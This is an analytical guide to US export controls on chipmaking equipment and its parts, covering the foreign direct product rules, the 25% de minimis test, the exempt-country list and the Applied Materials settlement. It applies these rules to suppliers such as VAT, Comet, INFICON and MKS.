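BIS added the zero thresholds to close a gap in the companion foreign direct product rules. Those rules cover equipment containing a chip made outside the United States in a plant that uses American technology or tools. Without the thresholds, a foreign tool with a chip made in Taiwan could have come under US law, while the same tool with a chip made in Texas would not have.

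Most Japanese and European toolmakers can avoid the first chip provision because it doesn't apply to equipment excluded from the underlying licence requirement. That exclusion covers most shipments from Japan and other places on the exempt-country list, and the 25% rule then applies to them as usual. It doesn't cover shipments from a factory in a country that is not on the list and does not have equivalent controls, even if a Japanese company owns the factory. The text of the second chip provision has no matching exception, but whether equipment it covers needs a licence also depends on the exporting country and company.

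#### Whether a US valve can trigger them

A plain American gate valve can't bring a foreign tool under US law through any of these provisions. It contains no chip, so it doesn't meet the two provisions of December 2024. The lithography provision doesn't mention chips, but the general rule behind it covers foreign goods that incorporate *controlled* American goods, and an EAR99 valve isn't controlled for China. (A nickel-lined valve under 2A226 is, so on a literal reading a single one could trigger the lithography provision.)

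In its 2024 explanation of the chip provisions, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to equipment containing American chips "(or other components)". The words in parentheses are not in the regulation, which requires the equipment to contain an integrated circuit. The bureau also wrote of equipment "incorporated in" a chip, rather than a chip incorporated in equipment, so its explanation is not a careful guide to the regulation's text.

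The generator differs because it has its own control electronics. If a chip on its circuit board is of US origin and fits an entry in Category 3, 4 or 5, the tool contains that chip. A motor-driven valve with a built-in controller could have the same effect. A US-origin chip inside a German generator also seems to count, because the second incorporation principle doesn't apply where there is no de minimis level.

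There is some doubt about whether an ordinary American chip counts under these provisions. A 3A991 chip is in Category 3, so it fits their wording. But its classification alone doesn't require a licence for China, and the general rule refers to controlled American goods, so a toolmaker could argue that only a more sensitive chip, such as one under 3A001, counts. BIS probably intended the wider reading, since it wanted these tools "controlled to the same extent" as tools containing foreign-made chips, and the provisions for foreign-made chips don't require a sensitive chip. Relying on the narrower reading would be risky without confirmation from BIS.

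The provisions can cover subsystems as well as whole tools, because Category 3B includes specially designed components for ordinary machines. A German generator classified under 3B991 that contains a US-origin chip is therefore subject to the EAR when it goes to a Footnote 5 toolmaker, even though the chip is worth far less than 25% of the generator's price.

### American tools that companies finish abroad

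The 25% rule applies only to foreign-made items, so an American company can't use it for a machine that it starts building in the United States and finishes abroad. Applied Materials made that mistake, which led to its settlement in February 2026. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* details the conduct, which the company admitted.

Applied makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Until September 2020 it shipped the main modules directly to SMIC in China without a licence, because nearly all of them were 3B991 items. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, its trade compliance staff began to discuss a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them to Korea with the parts needed to complete them. Applied's Korean subsidiary would finish and test the equipment and ship it to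 SMIC.

On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including those classified under 3B991. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied sought licences but didn't wait for them because it feared losing $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales to foreign competitors. Between March 2021 and June 2022, it sent equipment for 54 implanters to SMIC through Korea. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, which brought the total value of the shipments to about $126 million.

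Applied's compliance staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment and made it foreign, and they relied heavily on the hours of labour there. But substantial transformation is a customs law concept, and BIS pointed out that it does not appear in the EAR.

BIS concluded that the equipment was still of US origin when it left Korea. Production had begun in Massachusetts in response to SMIC's orders, and nearly all the parts needed to finish it, including the foreign ones, also came from there. The work in Korea did not create a foreign-made item that incorporated American parts, so there was no percentage of American content to calculate.

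Origin decided the case. Because 3B991 items don't count as controlled content for China, Applied's equipment would probably have passed the 25% test easily if it had been foreign-made, even if almost all its parts were American.

BIS treated two other parts of the same implanters differently: the outer enclosure and the factory interface, which provides automation. They came from factories in Asia and went directly from Singapore to SMIC. An implanter can't operate safely without them, but they were not subject to the EAR because they were foreign-made and neither the de minimis rule nor a foreign direct product rule covered them.

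The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described as the maximum the law allows. The order also requires two audits and imposes a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended on condition that Applied complies.

#### Where foreign manufacture begins

The clearest case after Applied's is a complete kit. If a Californian company ships every part of an etch tool to Malaysia for local workers to assemble, the tool almost certainly remains a US-origin item, so it is subject to the EAR even if controlled parts make up only 3% of its value. At the other extreme, a Japanese toolmaker that designs and builds a tool in Japan, and buys a few American subsystems for it, can use the 25% rule.

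Many American toolmakers' overseas factories are somewhere between the two. ArentFox Schiff complains that BIS gives companies no guidance beyond telling them to avoid Applied's exact conduct, and the criticism is largely justified. BIS relied on the fact that "little or no" foreign content reached Korea from outside the United States, but it didn't say how much would have been enough.

The order suggests that a factory in Singapore has a strong case that its tools are foreign-made if it starts production there, buys its frames, chambers and power supplies from Asian companies, and brings in only a gas box from California. The case is stronger if the factory makes the same tools for all its customers, because BIS stressed that Applied had set up the Korean process for a single restricted buyer. If half the modules arrive from California already partly built, it is uncertain whether the tools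 count as foreign-made. The company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under the EAR no one can rely on such an opinion as a ruling that an item is subject to the regulations.

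## Foreign-made equipment caught through US technology

Etch tools built in Singapore entirely from Asian parts have no US-origin content to count. They can still be subject to the EAR, because the foreign direct product rules in section 734.9 extend US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Hamamoto (2026) counts eleven types of rule in that section in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters.

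BIS used one of these rules against Huawei in 2020. In April 2023 it announced that an American maker of hard disk drives and its Singapore subsidiary would pay $300 million to settle a case under that rule. The case covered about 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. According to Hamamoto, the drives came under US law because an overseas plant had made them on equipment derived from US technology.

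The Huawei rule covers a product only if the product itself comes from US technology or from a plant that depends on it. The two rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 also cover equipment that merely contains something made in such a plant. BIS said it had found Chinese companies of concern still buying foreign tools that could not work without chips made with American technology.

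### The two rules of December 2024

The equipment rule covers the most sensitive machines, whoever the Chinese buyer is. The Footnote 5 rule covers most other chipmaking equipment, but only for particular buyers.

| | Equipment rule, section 734.9(k) | Footnote 5 rule, section 734.9(e)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The advanced-chip paragraphs of 3B001, including etching (c) and deposition (d), and mask inspection tools in 3B002.c | The rest of 3B001 and 3B002, and all of 3B903 and 3B991 to 3B994, apart from certain masks |
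| Destination or party | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Footnote 5 entities |
| What the exporter must know | That the item is going to one of those destinations | That a Footnote 5 entity is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into a part, component or machine that such an entity makes, buys or orders |

Reason to know is enough under both rules. Hamamoto reports that the Footnote 5 rule now also covers plants making advanced-node logic or DRAM chips in Macau and D:5 countries. BIS made the same change to the companion rule on US-origin chips.

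Under either rule, the item must also have one of these links to US technology:

- Technology: it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, for example because the maker built it from controlled American drawings.
- Plant: a plant outside the United States produced it, and the plant or one of its major components is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software.
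- Contents: it contains something that such a plant produced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gave 16 companies the Footnote 5 designation in an Entity List rule published alongside the equipment controls. Seven of them were already on the list. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists affiliates of SMIC, the memory chipmakers SwaySure and JHICC, and the contract chipmaker PXW among the 16. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. The Entity List still had 16 Footnote 5 entries in October 2026.

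Each company's entry sets out how BIS reviews licence applications. For SMIC, BIS applies a presumption of denial but reviews certain production items case by case (Holland & Knight, 2024). If an entry does not specify a policy, BIS reviews applications case by case when a foreign-made item that needs no licence would do the same job.

The second kind of knowledge in the Footnote 5 rule matters most to parts suppliers. Suppose a supplier sells a plasma generator to a Chinese toolmaker that isn't a Footnote 5 entity. The rule covers the sale if the supplier knows that the generator will go into an etcher that SMIC's Footnote 5 affiliate has ordered, even though the affiliate never deals with the supplier.

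### Why one chip is enough

Take a Japanese tool with no US-origin parts. Its controller contains a $5 chip from a plant in Taiwan. The contents link works like this:

1. The Taiwanese plant has at least one American machine on its production line, such as an etcher from Lam Research.
2. That machine is the direct product of US technology on the control list. Technology for ordinary 3B991 machines counts, so the chip doesn't have to be an advanced one.
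3. The machine is a major component of the plant, and it helped to produce the chip.
4. The Japanese tool contains the chip, so the tool is within the product scope.

The chip's price and its function in the tool don't matter at any point in this chain. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this the "Just One IC Rule" (IC means integrated circuit) and compares it to the princess and the pea. Its *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* also describes the two rules as a controversial use of the agency's authority over American know-how.

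A Japanese toolmaker rarely knows which machines a chip plant in Taiwan uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a red flag. If equipment matches one of the listed entries and contains at least one chip, the exporter must assume that the equipment meets the product scope unless the exporter can show otherwise. BIS based this on supply-chain data, which it said showed that American chipmaking tools, or foreign ones derived from US technology, were very common in chip plants.

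In theory, the toolmaker can rebut the assumption, but it would need evidence covering wafer fabrication, assembly, packaging and testing for every chip on every circuit board. A chip made entirely on Japanese and Dutch machines would still count if the packaging company had tested it on an American tester. Few toolmakers could gather that evidence, and a new circuit board supplier could make it out of date.

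Removing the chips from a piece of equipment wouldn't necessarily take it outside the rule. The text covers any "commodity" from a qualifying plant, so a power transistor or an optical sensor could bring the equipment within the rule too. A complete modern chipmaking tool almost automatically falls within the product scope. Parts are less certain to, because some have no electronics.

### Which parts the rules cover

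A part's links to US technology matter only if the part matches one of the listed entries. For the Footnote 5 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that matching items include specially designed parts, components and accessories, to the extent that each entry covers them.

It gave no such confirmation for the equipment rule, which lists paragraphs of 3B001 that describe machines. Components appear only in the heading of 3B001. The natural reading is that a component made solely for a machine in paragraph c or d falls under the same paragraph as that machine, as it does for ordinary licensing. A supplier could argue otherwise, but the component might then fall under the Footnote 5 rule as part of "the rest" of 3B001.

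The table applies the rules to foreign-made versions of the parts classified earlier, assuming they contain nothing of US origin.

| Foreign-made part | Matching entry | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless-steel gate valve | None | Outside | Outside |
| Capacitance pressure gauge | 2B230 | Outside | Outside |
| Generator that ordinary etchers also use | 3B991 | Outside | Within, because of its control electronics |
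| 12-element chuck made only for a 3B993 tool | 3B993 | Outside | Within if it contains a chip or has another link |
| 24-element chuck made only for a 3B001.c tool | 3B001 | Probably within if it contains a chip or has another link | Probably outside |

The gauge is an exception because neither of these rules covers Category 2 of the control list. A Swiss-made one is outside both rules even if it is full of chips, while an American-made one needs a licence for China whoever buys it.

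A small design choice can determine whether a chuck has a link to US technology. A plain ceramic plate with electrodes and heaters, made in Japan on Japanese equipment, may have none. If the maker builds the temperature controller into the chuck, the chuck has the link because it contains chips. When the controller is in a separate box instead, that box has the link and the chuck may not.

A German generator is outside both rules when it goes to a Chinese plant that makes older chips and isn't a Footnote 5 entity. It is subject to the EAR when it goes to SMIC's Footnote 5 affiliate, but a German company shipping it from Germany generally doesn't need a licence.

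### The exempt-country list

Supplement no. 4 to Part 742 names 33 countries: every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The list includes the home countries of Tokyo Electron, ASML, VAT and Trumpf.

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel all make chipmaking equipment, but none of them is on the list. South Korea and Israel have their own toolmakers, while Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have factories in Singapore or Malaysia. The United States isn't on the list either, which affects American companies that ship from abroad.

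#### Under the equipment rule

The exclusion depends mainly on where the exporting company is located. A company in a listed country needs no licence under the rule, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security describe the exclusion the same way. Otherwise, the owner's nationality doesn't matter, so an American company's subsidiary in Germany qualifies just as a German company does.

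A company in an unlisted country can qualify if that country has equivalent controls, meaning that it has the item on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. The 33 listed countries don't have to meet this demanding standard. An exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a country qualifies.

Because the test is the exporter's location, it could matter which company in a group makes the sale. If a Japanese parent takes delivery of a tool from its Singapore factory and ships it to China from Japan, the exporter is in Japan. If the factory ships the tool directly to China and the parent only signs the contract, the parent could still claim to be the exporter, but BIS could reasonably say the factory was.

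#### Under the Footnote 5 rule

A separate provision, section 744.11(a)(2)(v), sets the licence requirements for Footnote 5 entities. It looks first at the country of export and then, for some countries, at the exporter's headquarters. As published in December 2024, it works like this:

- From a listed country: an exporter needs a licence only if it is a Chinese or other D:5 company or has a parent there, and only for 3B993 items.
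- From South Korea, which is in Country Group A:5 but not on the exempt-country list: an exporter needs a licence for 3B993 items unless South Korea has equivalent controls on them.
- From Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, which are outside A:5: a company from a listed country needs a licence only for 3B993 items. A company from anywhere else, including the United States, needs one for every type of equipment the rule covers.

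The list exempts most shipments to Footnote 5 entities. Hamamoto describes the exemption as covering companies headquartered in the listed countries, but the December 2024 text excludes only companies with owners from China or another D:5 country.

The text is unclear about subsidiaries. It refers to an entity that "is headquartered or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" in a given country. If a Japanese toolmaker's subsidiary has its own headquarters in Singapore, it would literally count as both a Singaporean and a Japanese exporter. BIS probably meant the ultimate parent's headquarters to determine the country, since the lighter treatment for companies from listed countries would otherwise help hardly any overseas subsidiaries.

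#### Sales inside China

The exemptions are much weaker once the goods are in China, because the exclusion from the equipment rule's licence requirement covers exports and reexports but not transfers within a country. A Japanese toolmaker's Shanghai office apparently needs a licence to sell a 3B001 demonstration machine to a local plant, although the company could have shipped the same machine from Japan without one.

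A company with a Japanese parent needs a licence to sell 3B993 items from stock in China to Footnote 5 entities, while one with an American or Korean parent needs a licence for everything in the rule. A Japanese supplier therefore has a reason to keep its 3B993 spares in Japan and ship them to order, even if the customer has to wait longer for repairs.

#### The older rules

The list does not apply to the older rules for Huawei and its affiliates (Footnote 1) or for certain supercomputer-related companies (Footnote 4). Those rules cover any kind of product, and Hamamoto finds no exemption in them for shipments from Japan. But they are narrower in one respect, because they cover a tool only if the tool itself is a product of the specified technology or of a qualifying plant, not merely because it contains a chip.

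### One tool, from Japan and from Singapore

Suppose a Japanese toolmaker sells a machine, listed in 3B001.d, that fills tiny gaps with cobalt. The company builds the same model in Japan and Singapore. The machine has no US-origin parts, and its controller contains a Taiwanese chip. The buyer is a Chinese-owned plant that makes older chips and is not on the Entity List.

The machine from Japan is subject to the EAR because it matches a listed paragraph and contains a chip, and the toolmaker knows it is going to China. The equipment rule's licence requirement doesn't apply, because the toolmaker is in a listed country and has no Chinese parent. The machine may still need a licence from the Japanese government.

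If the machine is exported from Singapore instead, it is subject to the EAR for the same reasons. But Singapore is an unlisted country, so the exporter needs a US licence unless Singapore has equivalent controls. BIS would review an application for this plant case by case, but would generally apply a presumption of denial if the plant made advanced-node chips.

The next table extends the comparison to other exporters and less sensitive tools. It covers only the licence requirements that the two rules impose and treats a subsidiary as having its parent's nationality.

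| Exporter | 3B001.d tool to any plant in China | 3B993 tool to a Footnote 5 entity | 3B991 tool to a Footnote 5 entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| American company, from Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No licence |
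| Japanese company, from Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence | No licence |
| American company, from Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |

The same pattern applies to parts. An American company needs a US licence to ship a 3B991 generator from its Singapore factory to a Footnote 5 entity, while a Japanese company with a neighbouring factory can ship an equivalent generator without one.

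### Exempt tools are still subject to the EAR

The exempt-country list removes a licence requirement, but the tool is still subject to the EAR, and some other EAR controls apply to any such item. These include the chip-plant control and the ordinary Entity List requirement for many Chinese companies.

On a literal reading, a Japanese deposition tool that is exempt under the equipment rule could still need a US licence if it goes to an advanced plant or a listed buyer. BIS removed one overlap in December 2024 by excluding sales to Footnote 5 entities from the chip-plant control. The rule published at that time had no similar exclusion for other advanced plants.

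The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably didn't intend the literal result, which would leave the exemption useful mainly for sales of advanced equipment to unlisted plants making older chips. When BIS explained the Footnote 5 rule, it said the rule "does not generally apply" to the listed destinations. That statement gives a Japanese or Dutch exporter a good argument, but less protection than an express exclusion would. Asking BIS first would be sensible for a large sale to an advanced plant.

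The chip provisions of section 744.6, which restrict US persons, cover only items that are *not* subject to the EAR. Because a single chip now brings most advanced foreign tools bound for China under US jurisdiction, those provisions apparently no longer cover an American who approves their shipment. An American company could therefore help send an exempt Japanese tool to China without a licence under section 744.6, unless one of the broader requirements applied to the tool itself.

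### Why partners are exempt

BIS said it excused the listed countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern." BIS relied on these governments' ability to impose controls and did not require them to have adopted the same ones.

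The first reason fits the omission of Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which don't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but not the omission of South Korea, which does. BIS gave South Korea lighter treatment under the Footnote 5 rule, so it may have seen the country as an intermediate case, though it didn't say so.

The exemption also excludes much of the equipment the rules seem to cover, because Japan and the Netherlands are the leading foreign sources of advanced tools and most shipments from both are exempt. The rules still apply mainly to equipment from Israel and from factories in Asia outside Japan, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described their purpose as extending existing restrictions on American equipment to foreign-made equipment. BIS expected the whole December 2024 rule, including its new controls on memory chips, to produce only 75 more licence applications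 a year.

A toolmaker can move production from California to Malaysia, or from Japan to Singapore, more easily than it can replace its engineers. US rules on foreign-made equipment make such a move less useful as a way around controls at home. They also give countries without an exemption a reason to adopt their own controls, since their exporters would then no longer need a US licence for the most advanced tools.

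### The complaint from American companies

American toolmakers can object that this restricts them more than their foreign rivals. A 3B001.d deposition tool made in California needs a US licence for any buyer in China, while the sale of a competing Japanese tool depends mainly on the Japanese government. If Japan is more lenient, the Chinese plant can buy the Japanese tool and the American company loses the sale.

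The strength of the complaint depends on where the tool is made. For tools made in the United States and Japan, the difference is only as large as the gap between the two countries' controls. The case for exempting Japan is also fairly strong for these tools, because Japan has agreed to restrict its own companies and is unlikely to welcome a US licence requirement on top of its own. If Japan withdrew its cooperation, the United States would have to enforce the rules against companies whose factories, staff and records are all abroad.

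The difference in treatment is harder to defend in Singapore. An American company and a Japanese company can make equivalent 3B991 tools there for the same Footnote 5 customer, under the same local law, but only the American company needs a US licence. Cooperation with Tokyo doesn't explain this well, unless Japan controls what its companies ship from Singapore. BIS's review policy reduces the difference, because the Japanese tool is a reason to consider the American application case by case. But the policy doesn't help if the customer's Entity List entry sets a presumption of denial, and even a successful applicant has to wait for its licence while its competitor ships.

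BIS could remove this difference without affecting exports from Japan. It could tighten the control by requiring licences for Japanese and European companies' factories in unlisted countries, or loosen it by treating American companies there the same as Japanese ones. Some members of Congress want to go further and narrow the exemption for partner countries themselves.

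## Swiss, German and Japanese suppliers

US law generally restricts foreign makers of subsystems less than foreign toolmakers. A complete etch tool nearly always contains a chip and matches an entry in the foreign direct product rules, but a valve or pressure gauge often matches no entry that those rules cover. A Swiss company can therefore usually sell one to a Chinese toolmaker without a US licence. This is true even if the toolmaker is on the Entity List, because the ordinary Entity List requirement applies only to items subject to the EAR. Swiss law, however, requires a licence for many pressure gauges.

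### Six questions for a foreign-made part

Suppose a company outside the United States sells a part directly to a Chinese toolmaker or chip plant. These questions decide whether US law applies:

1. Place: did the company make the part in the United States, or will it ship the part from or through there?
2. US content: do controlled US-origin parts exceed 25% of the part's value? (For some buyers, a single US-origin chip is enough.)
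3. US technology: did specified American technology, or a plant that depends on it, produce the part or something inside it?
4. Classification: does the part match an entry that one of the foreign direct product rules covers?
5. Buyer: do those rules cover the destination, the buyer or the company that ordered the finished machine?
6. Americans: will a US person approve the shipment, deliver the part or service it?

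A part is subject to the EAR if it meets either the location test or the 25% threshold for controlled US content. The foreign direct product rules apply only if the part has all three of a link to US technology, a matching classification, and a covered buyer or destination.

This helps suppliers a good deal, since it is very hard to rule out a link to US technology in anything with a circuit board. A sensible supplier checks the classification and the buyer first. It can also ask its own suppliers for a certificate stating that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later sale met the destination or buyer test. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a model certificate but doesn't require its use.

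If a part is subject to the EAR, the supplier has to check the list, end-use and end-user controls, as an American exporter would. If it isn't, the supplier only has to check whether the restrictions on Americans' involvement apply.

#### Where a plain valve can still be caught

Huawei is the buyer most likely to be an exception to this result, because the older rule for it and its listed affiliates covers any kind of product. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's table of all the rules, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a valve needs only a link to certain American electronics, computer or telecoms technology to be covered. A single "major component" of the plant that made the valve can provide that link, and major components include testing equipment if it is essential to production.

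Suppose a Swiss company tests every motorised valve on an American signal analyser. The valve is subject to the EAR if the analyser counts as a major component and is a direct product of the specified technology, and the company knows that the valve will go to Huawei or into a machine that Huawei has ordered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the valve then needs a licence or a licence exception, whatever country it ships from.

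An older rule covers foreign products that fall under entries controlled for national security reasons, including 3B001. It applies when a company makes the product directly from US technology that required a written assurance about where the technology and its products would go. If a Japanese company makes a 3B001 chuck from US drawings it received under such an assurance, the chuck is subject to the EAR when it goes to China. The exempt-country list apparently doesn't exempt the chuck, because the list covers only equipment that is subject to the EAR under the newer provisions.

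Suppliers may also have trouble getting American parts. Under the toolmaking control, an American company needs a licence to ship a listed control board to Germany if it knows the board will go into a generator for a Chinese company's etchers. The German company may then be unable to get the board, even though its generator would have been outside US law. This is less likely with ordinary chips that a distributor sells for a catalogue product, because the distributor rarely knows who will buy the generator.

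### VAT's valves

VAT makes vacuum valves in Switzerland, Malaysia and Romania. It had net sales of CHF 942 million in 2024 and about 3,200 employees. It sells to makers of chips, displays, solar cells and vacuum coatings, as well as to industry and research laboratories.

The EAR does not apply to a standard stainless-steel gate valve from VAT's Swiss factory if the valve contains no controlled American parts and the buyer has no connection with Huawei. This is true even if the buyer is a Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List.

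The result is the same if the valve comes from Malaysia. The company has set up a second plant in Penang, and its new factory in Arad, Romania, supplies the rest of the group. Malaysia is not on the exempt-country list, but that list matters only for items that US law already covers, so a valve that matches no entry does not need an exemption.

Custom valves are harder to classify. VAT counts "specification wins", where a customer chooses a VAT product for a new machine, and around half of its recent wins were in leading-edge applications. Some of those products are presumably standard valves with a different flange. But a fast pressure-control valve that VAT developed for one controlled etch tool and uses nowhere else could be a specially designed component. If the valve has a built-in controller, it also contains chips.

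Suppose a Chinese toolmaker is building a 3B993 tool for a Footnote 5 chipmaker. VAT can ship a valve made for it from Switzerland without a US licence, but needs one to ship the same valve from Penang. For a Swiss-owned company in a country such as Malaysia, the licence requirement covers only 3B993 items, so a valve made for an ordinary 3B991 etcher would need no licence from either place.

Shipping a valve from Penang through Zurich would not avoid the controls. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an item that only passes through a country on its way to a known destination counts as a shipment to that destination.

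### Comet's generators and matching networks

Comet's products include vacuum capacitors, radio-frequency generators and matching networks, according to its *Notes to the consolidated financial statements*. Its plasma business had sales of CHF 257.1 million in 2025, more than half of the group's total.

The company is Swiss, but the work is spread widely. Comet's *Higher-performing organization* gives these locations for the radio-frequency side:

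- Flamatt, Switzerland: headquarters, development and manufacturing
- Aachen, Germany: development and manufacturing of generators
- Penang, Malaysia: high-volume manufacturing and servicing of matching networks
- Shanghai, China: manufacturing, sales and service for the Chinese market
- San Jose, California: development

The Aachen generators fall under the same rule as the German generator described earlier. If ordinary etchers also use them, Comet needs no US licence to ship them from Germany, even for a machine that a Footnote 5 entity has ordered.

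Comet plans to shift some manufacturing gradually from more expensive sites to Penang, a less favourable location under US law. Its new building there will more than double the site's capacity and is due to be fully operational in late 2026. For most products, the move makes no legal difference. The exception, as with VAT's custom valve, is a matching network made solely for a 3B993 tool that a Footnote 5 entity has ordered.

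#### Designs from California and production in Shanghai

The San Jose office probably creates more legal work for Comet than the Malaysian factory. Technology that engineers develop in California is subject to the EAR. If they send drawings for a 3B991 matching network to the Shanghai factory, the toolmaking control applies, because the drawings are a listed item sent for the production of chipmaking components in China. BIS would start from a presumption of approval because Comet is Swiss. The temporary general licence might also cover the transfer until 31 December 2026 if the work met its conditions.

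If the Shanghai factory works from Swiss drawings and uses no listed American parts, the toolmaking control does not apply, and the factory can sell an ordinary matching network to a Chinese toolmaker without a US licence. For a Footnote 5 buyer, a licence is again required only for 3B993 items, because the factory's parent is Swiss.

A product that contains no chips can also have a link to US technology through American drawings. A plain capacitor assembly built directly from listed California drawings has that link, while the same assembly built from Swiss drawings may not. The link matters only if the assembly matches a covered entry and goes to a covered buyer, but a company with poor records of who designed what can't easily show which of its products are affected.

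Comet would also be wise to keep any American subsidiary out of decisions about servicing foreign-made equipment at advanced Chinese plants, because the US-person exclusion covers employees but not the subsidiary.

Comet told investors in its 2023 reporting that it complies with export controls and sanctions across its markets, and that failure to comply could delay shipments and lead to heavy fines. Comet's *Annual Report 2025* lists geopolitical tensions, tariffs and trade restrictions as pressures on the industry. Neither statement separates the effect of export controls from that of tariffs.

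### INFICON's pressure gauges

Factory location matters more for gauges than for valves or generators. The nuclear entry 2B230 restricts exports of a typical American-made gauge to any Chinese buyer, while the newer foreign direct product rules don't cover a foreign-made one.

INFICON's *2025 Annual Report* describes production in Europe, China, the rest of Asia and North America. The parent company is in Bad Ragaz, Switzerland, and the group's main sites include Cologne, Shanghai, Balzers in Liechtenstein, and Syracuse in New York. China accounted for $190.7 million of sales, or 28%.

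If INFICON makes the gauge in Syracuse, it is of US origin even though the company is Swiss. Exporting it to a Chinese solar-cell factory then requires a US licence, just as exporting it to an advanced fab does. The same model made in Cologne is outside US law if it has little controlled American content, though it needs a German licence.

#### Moving a product line to Malaysia

In 2025 INFICON opened a factory in Malaysia and moved several product lines between regions, which it said helped it and its customers avoid "some heavy tariffs and barriers". It didn't identify the lines or say that US export controls were the reason. But moving a gauge's production to Malaysia would bring a legal advantage under those controls, provided that the factory there really makes the gauge.

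To take the gauge outside the EAR, the move would have to reduce controlled US-origin content to 25% or less of its price. Suppose the Malaysian gauge sells for $1,000 and contains a $300 sensor cell from Syracuse, which is itself classified under 2B230. Controlled US-origin content is 30%, so the gauge is subject to the EAR and still needs a US licence for China. With $250 of such content, it would be exactly at the limit and outside the EAR. The sensor cells and the drawings for making them may also need US licences to go to Malaysia.

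Moving was also expensive for INFICON, which had to run duplicate capacity for a time. Its operating margin fell from 20.3% to 16.7%, partly because of set-up and staff costs. Sales to chip and vacuum-coating customers fell by 2.9%, which the company attributed mostly to trade and technology disputes, but its total sales in China rose slightly. The disputes therefore seem to have cost INFICON money without closing the Chinese market to it.

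#### The gap at Balzers

Liechtenstein is in a customs union with Switzerland, but it isn't on the list of 33 exempt countries or in Country Group A:5. On a literal reading of the rules, an INFICON company in Balzers is therefore in the same position as one in Malaysia.

Liechtenstein's omission has no effect on a gauge under 2B230. It would matter if a factory in Balzers made a sensor solely for a 3B993 tool that a Footnote 5 entity had ordered, since the sensor would need a US licence that it wouldn't need if it came from a factory in Switzerland. The omission looks like an oversight, because Liechtenstein relies largely on Swiss export controls, but a company would be safer asking BIS before relying on that view.

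### An American supplier shipping from Malaysia

MKS, the American maker of gauges, flow controllers and generators, has been building what it calls a supercenter factory in Malaysia. It told shareholders that production would ramp up in the second half of 2026. In a hypothetical case, the factory might make a generator classified under 3B991, mostly from Asian parts.

The Malaysian generator is not subject to the EAR if an unlisted Chinese toolmaker orders it, even though its maker is American-owned. The same sale from Colorado would need a licence, and the application would generally face a presumption of denial. The American parent can normally approve the Malaysian sale, because the US-person rules don't cover ordinary parts for toolmakers.

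The advantage is smaller than it looks. Based on the Applied Materials case, BIS may treat the generator as a US-origin item if American workers partly build it and Malaysian workers finish it. US controls also cover listed parts that a foreign factory builds into its products. MKS knows its customers much better than a chip distributor does, so it would have trouble claiming ignorance when it sends listed control boards from the United States for a Chinese toolmaker's order. The route works best if the Malaysian factory buys its electronics in Asia.

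Once a Footnote 5 entity has ordered the machine, a supplier's ownership affects whether it needs a licence. MKS needs one, while Comet would not need one for an equivalent product from its own Malaysian factory.

The table compares these routes for foreign-made products that contain electronics and have less than 25% controlled US-origin content, sold to buyers with no connection to Huawei.

| Product and route | For a machine with no Footnote 5 link | For a machine that a Footnote 5 entity ordered |
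|---|---|---|
| VAT's standard gate valve, from Switzerland or Malaysia | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Comet's 3B991 generator, from Germany | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR, no licence |
| Comet's 3B991 matching network, from Malaysia | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR, no licence |
| Comet's matching network made only for a 3B993 tool, from Malaysia | Outside the EAR | Licence |
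| MKS's 3B991 generator, from Malaysia | Outside the EAR | Licence |
| INFICON's 2B230 gauge, from Germany or Malaysia | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The left-hand column doesn't cover plants that the supplier knows make advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, because BIS has extended the Footnote 5 rule to those plants.

If the suspended 50% Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027, a German supplier will have to check who owns a Chinese customer as well as the customer's name. A plain Swiss valve would generally stay outside the EAR, whoever owned the customer.

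### The suppliers' own laws

A part that needs no licence under US law may still need one under the law of the supplier's country. Japan, Germany and Switzerland all belong to the main export control regimes, and their control lists share much of their wording with the American one. Their laws differ from US law mainly in their rules on buyers and end uses.

#### Japan

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The controls apply to every destination. Exporters can use simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, but sales to China require individual licences. The ministry added certain electron microscopes for chip imaging in 2024 and further chip-related items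 in 2025.

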